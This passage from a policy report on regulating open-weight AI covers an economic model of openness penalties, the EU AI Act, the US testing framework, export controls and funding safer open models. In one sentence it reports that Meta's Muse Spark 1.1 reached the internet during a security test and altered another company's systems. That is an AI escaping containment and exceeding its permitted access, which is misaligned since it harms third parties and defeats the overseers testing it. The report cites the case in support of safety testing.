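Some laws encourage openness by excusing open models from duties that closed ones have. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, studied how a developer would respond. In their model, each AI system has an openness score, ω, from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything public). The regulator sets a threshold, θ, and a developer that scores below it pays a penalty, p. After the developer chooses ω, a second firm adapts the system for a specialised use, and the two share the revenue. The developer's payoff is

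(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where p applies only if ω is below θ. Here α₀ is the base model's performance and α₁ is its performance after adaptation, which also equals the revenue. δ is the developer's share of revenue when the model is closed, ε is the reputation it gains from openness and c is the cost of running the model. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting and releasing it.

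Proposition 3 gives the penalty that makes a developer open up to the threshold instead of staying fully closed:

p ≥ θ × (α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁)

A better base model needs a bigger penalty, because it earns more when closed and costs more to open. The table, calculated for this report directly from the payoff above, uses δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01. Proposition 3 gives somewhat higher penalties because it assumes the adapted product is equally good whether the model is open or closed.

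| Base performance | Threshold | Payoff if closed, before the penalty | Payoff if opened to the threshold | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.45 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.45 | −0.18 | None works |

With the weak model, the regulator can get more openness by raising the threshold, since a small penalty is enough to enforce it. With the strong model, the higher threshold fails at any penalty. The developer stays closed and pays until the penalty reaches 2.45, then withdraws the model altogether. Here the regulator has to keep the threshold low and make the penalty large. (In the full model the two firms renegotiate their shares when the rules change, so the exact figures would differ.)

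Qiu and colleagues also found that, for weak models, some rules benefit both the developer and the firm that adapts its model, because the adapting firm improves the product so much. For strong models, a rule can at best move money from the developer to the adapting firm.

The analysis leaves out rival developers and the harm a model might do. The penalty falls on a lab that keeps its weights private for safety, but not on a spoiler that planned to publish anyway. For dangerous models, the penalty should fall on publishing instead. It would have to exceed the spoiler's gain, so the cloud company would need to face a penalty of more than $80 million, or more than $320 million if the chance of enforcement is one in four.

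### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from some of its technical documentation requirements. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. They then have to test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, as a closed lab would. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code accompanying the Act emphasises safeguards before release, because developers can't easily monitor open models afterwards.

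This is close to a rule based on danger, although computing is only a rough measure of danger. The fines are a weaker deterrent than they look. A company the size of Amazon could be fined roughly $20 billion, or 3% of turnover, but a startup with little revenue faces at most €15 million, which is less than the cloud company's gain in the example. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but it can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

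### America's voluntary framework

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked developers to let the government test advanced models before release. The final version gave the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. White House adviser David Sacks, quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, said the shorter period let labs take part without delaying their releases.

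The framework that followed in August covers only closed American models with leading hacking ability, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Participation is voluntary, but executives said refusing would be risky. The administration hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't be sure which models it covers, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*.

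The exemption gives open models a modest advantage. Using Zhang and colleagues' rate for competition from open models alone, this report estimates that a lab would lose about 4% of its market share to those models if it waited 30 days and about 12% if it waited 90 days.

Exempting open-weight models from the government's risk review also makes little sense as safety policy. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason why publishing them should excuse that version from testing. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the industry on 4 August that they might add open models to the review.

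The government has already shown that it can control a closed lab much more easily than one that releases its weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights, and Lawfare reports that it advertised the model's borderless access.

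### Washington after Kimi K3

In July, administration officials considered sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says the administration backed off after industry protests and decided to focus on making American models more competitive.

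That was still roughly the position in early December. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). By mid-October the government hadn't put any Chinese lab on its trade blacklist over distillation. The House committee's report of 20 November listed building an American alternative as its first recommendation. But the software industry evidently still saw a threat, since on 2 December the Business Software Alliance was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

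### Whom would restrictions protect?

The best argument in the industry letter is that if only a handful of closed labs sell advanced AI, one breach or failure can affect everyone, and customers have little protection against high prices. The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find faults in open ones. Just Security adds that shutting down American open models would push other countries towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress.

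The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They oppose prohibition and premature restrictions, but their position allows a narrow rule based on demonstrated danger.

Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. According to The Decoder's summary, both Anthropic and OpenAI also pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, though OpenAI later signed the letter.

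In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called harmless open models "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American labs from competition without stopping criminals. Anthropic wanted chip controls, action against large-scale copying, and compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

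Amodei's answer to the letter's argument about defenders is persuasive for biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. The letter's argument is stronger for hacking, because defenders can patch software much faster. A sensible rule could set different limits for biology and hacking.

Anthropic's proposals would still help Anthropic. A lab with $17 billion of quarterly revenue could easily afford a $10 million test, but a university might not be able to. Exempting less capable models would spare most small developers, but not a small developer that builds a very capable model cheaply. The test would also be harder for an open model to pass, because an evaluator has to assume that users will remove its safeguards. This extra difficulty reflects a real difference in danger, but it still gives closed labs a commercial advantage.

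Any licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks regulators should include speech protections anyway.

### A spoiler in another country

A national law can leave the lab it binds worse off. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 2 for releasing would cut the payoff for releasing alone from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both release from 1 to −1. Each lab would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did, and both would get 3. But if the rival is abroad and escapes the fine, it releases and gets 4, while the lab that obeys the law gets 0. Without the law, both would release and get 1 each, so the law prevents one release but lowers the obedient lab's payoff from 1 to 0.

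The table gives this report's judgement of how each tool would work against a foreign spoiler.

| Tool | Main term it changes | Effect on a foreign spoiler | Effect on harmless cheap models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | K | Limited to local sales and hosting | Small, if the test is cheap |
| Liability | H | Weak, unless hosts are liable too | Small |
| Predatory-pricing law | X | Very weak | Discourages them |
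| Import duties | R and C | Could reach paid hosting, but not downloads | Makes them dearer |
| Chip controls | K | Strong if enforced | Makes foreign ones worse |
| Limits on copying | K | Moderate | Small, if ordinary distillation stays legal |
| Public funding for safer open models | X | Moderate | Creates more of them |

The law can reach a foreign developer most easily through the companies that host its models. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety test and enforce the ban through cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. Ordinary businesses would then stop using the banned models, but a criminal could still run them on a foreign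 server. The ban would therefore reduce the spoiler's sales more than it would reduce the danger.

MacCarthy proposes making testing a condition of selling in the United States and using that requirement as leverage in talks with China. Amodei also thinks that testing has to be global, and that China might agree to limits on biological weapons out of self-interest. Beijing may have its own reasons to restrict releases. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI, including open weights.

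### Paying for safer free models

A government that can't stop a foreign release could reduce the spoiler's payoff by funding a safe free model first, just as a lab could by publishing its own. This works wherever the spoiler is based. But the public model also cuts the closed labs' margins, and it gives chip and cloud companies the cheap complement to their products that they wanted, at taxpayers' expense.

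The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade that wouldn't need much public money. Labs would get the antitrust exemption they have asked for, and in return they would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after the models passed independent risk evaluations. It argues that Chinese models win mainly on price, and that developers can't plan around occasional American releases.

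The idea is attractive because it lets labs cooperate while increasing competition. Its success depends heavily on how good the free models have to be. In the earlier example, a lab could publish a model of quality 6.5 and still cover its costs, but having to publish one of quality 8 would have bankrupted it. A spoiler could also ignore the bargain if it didn't want the exemption.

### Can a rule target danger and ignore price?

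A ban on publishing models that matched Mythos Preview at hacking would probably have stopped GLM-5.3 but allowed Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot could have kept taking customers from Anthropic. So a rule can leave much of the price competition in place.

A legal ban on releasing the dangerous capability wouldn't rescue the restrained lab. In the payoff model, a lab facing a free model of quality 8 could survive only by releasing that capability. Under the ban, it has to cut costs, find other income or close. The public no longer depends on the lab's willingness to hold back the capability, but may lose a careful developer. A government could pay for particular safety work without protecting the company, as long as any lab could compete for the money.

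Dangerous and useful abilities will often be hard to separate, because a model that is good at programming tends to be good at finding flaws in programs. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make open models safer. If developers could remove the dangerous part cheaply, customers would lose little under a safety rule. Until then, the rule would block some useful free models, and closed labs would profit even if the regulator cared only about safety.

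The regulator could reduce that advantage by letting a developer whose weights fail the test sell hosted access instead, with the same safeguards it requires of closed labs. A cloud company could still charge very little for the model and profit from the computing. A small developer without a data centre would have to rent one, quite possibly from a competitor.
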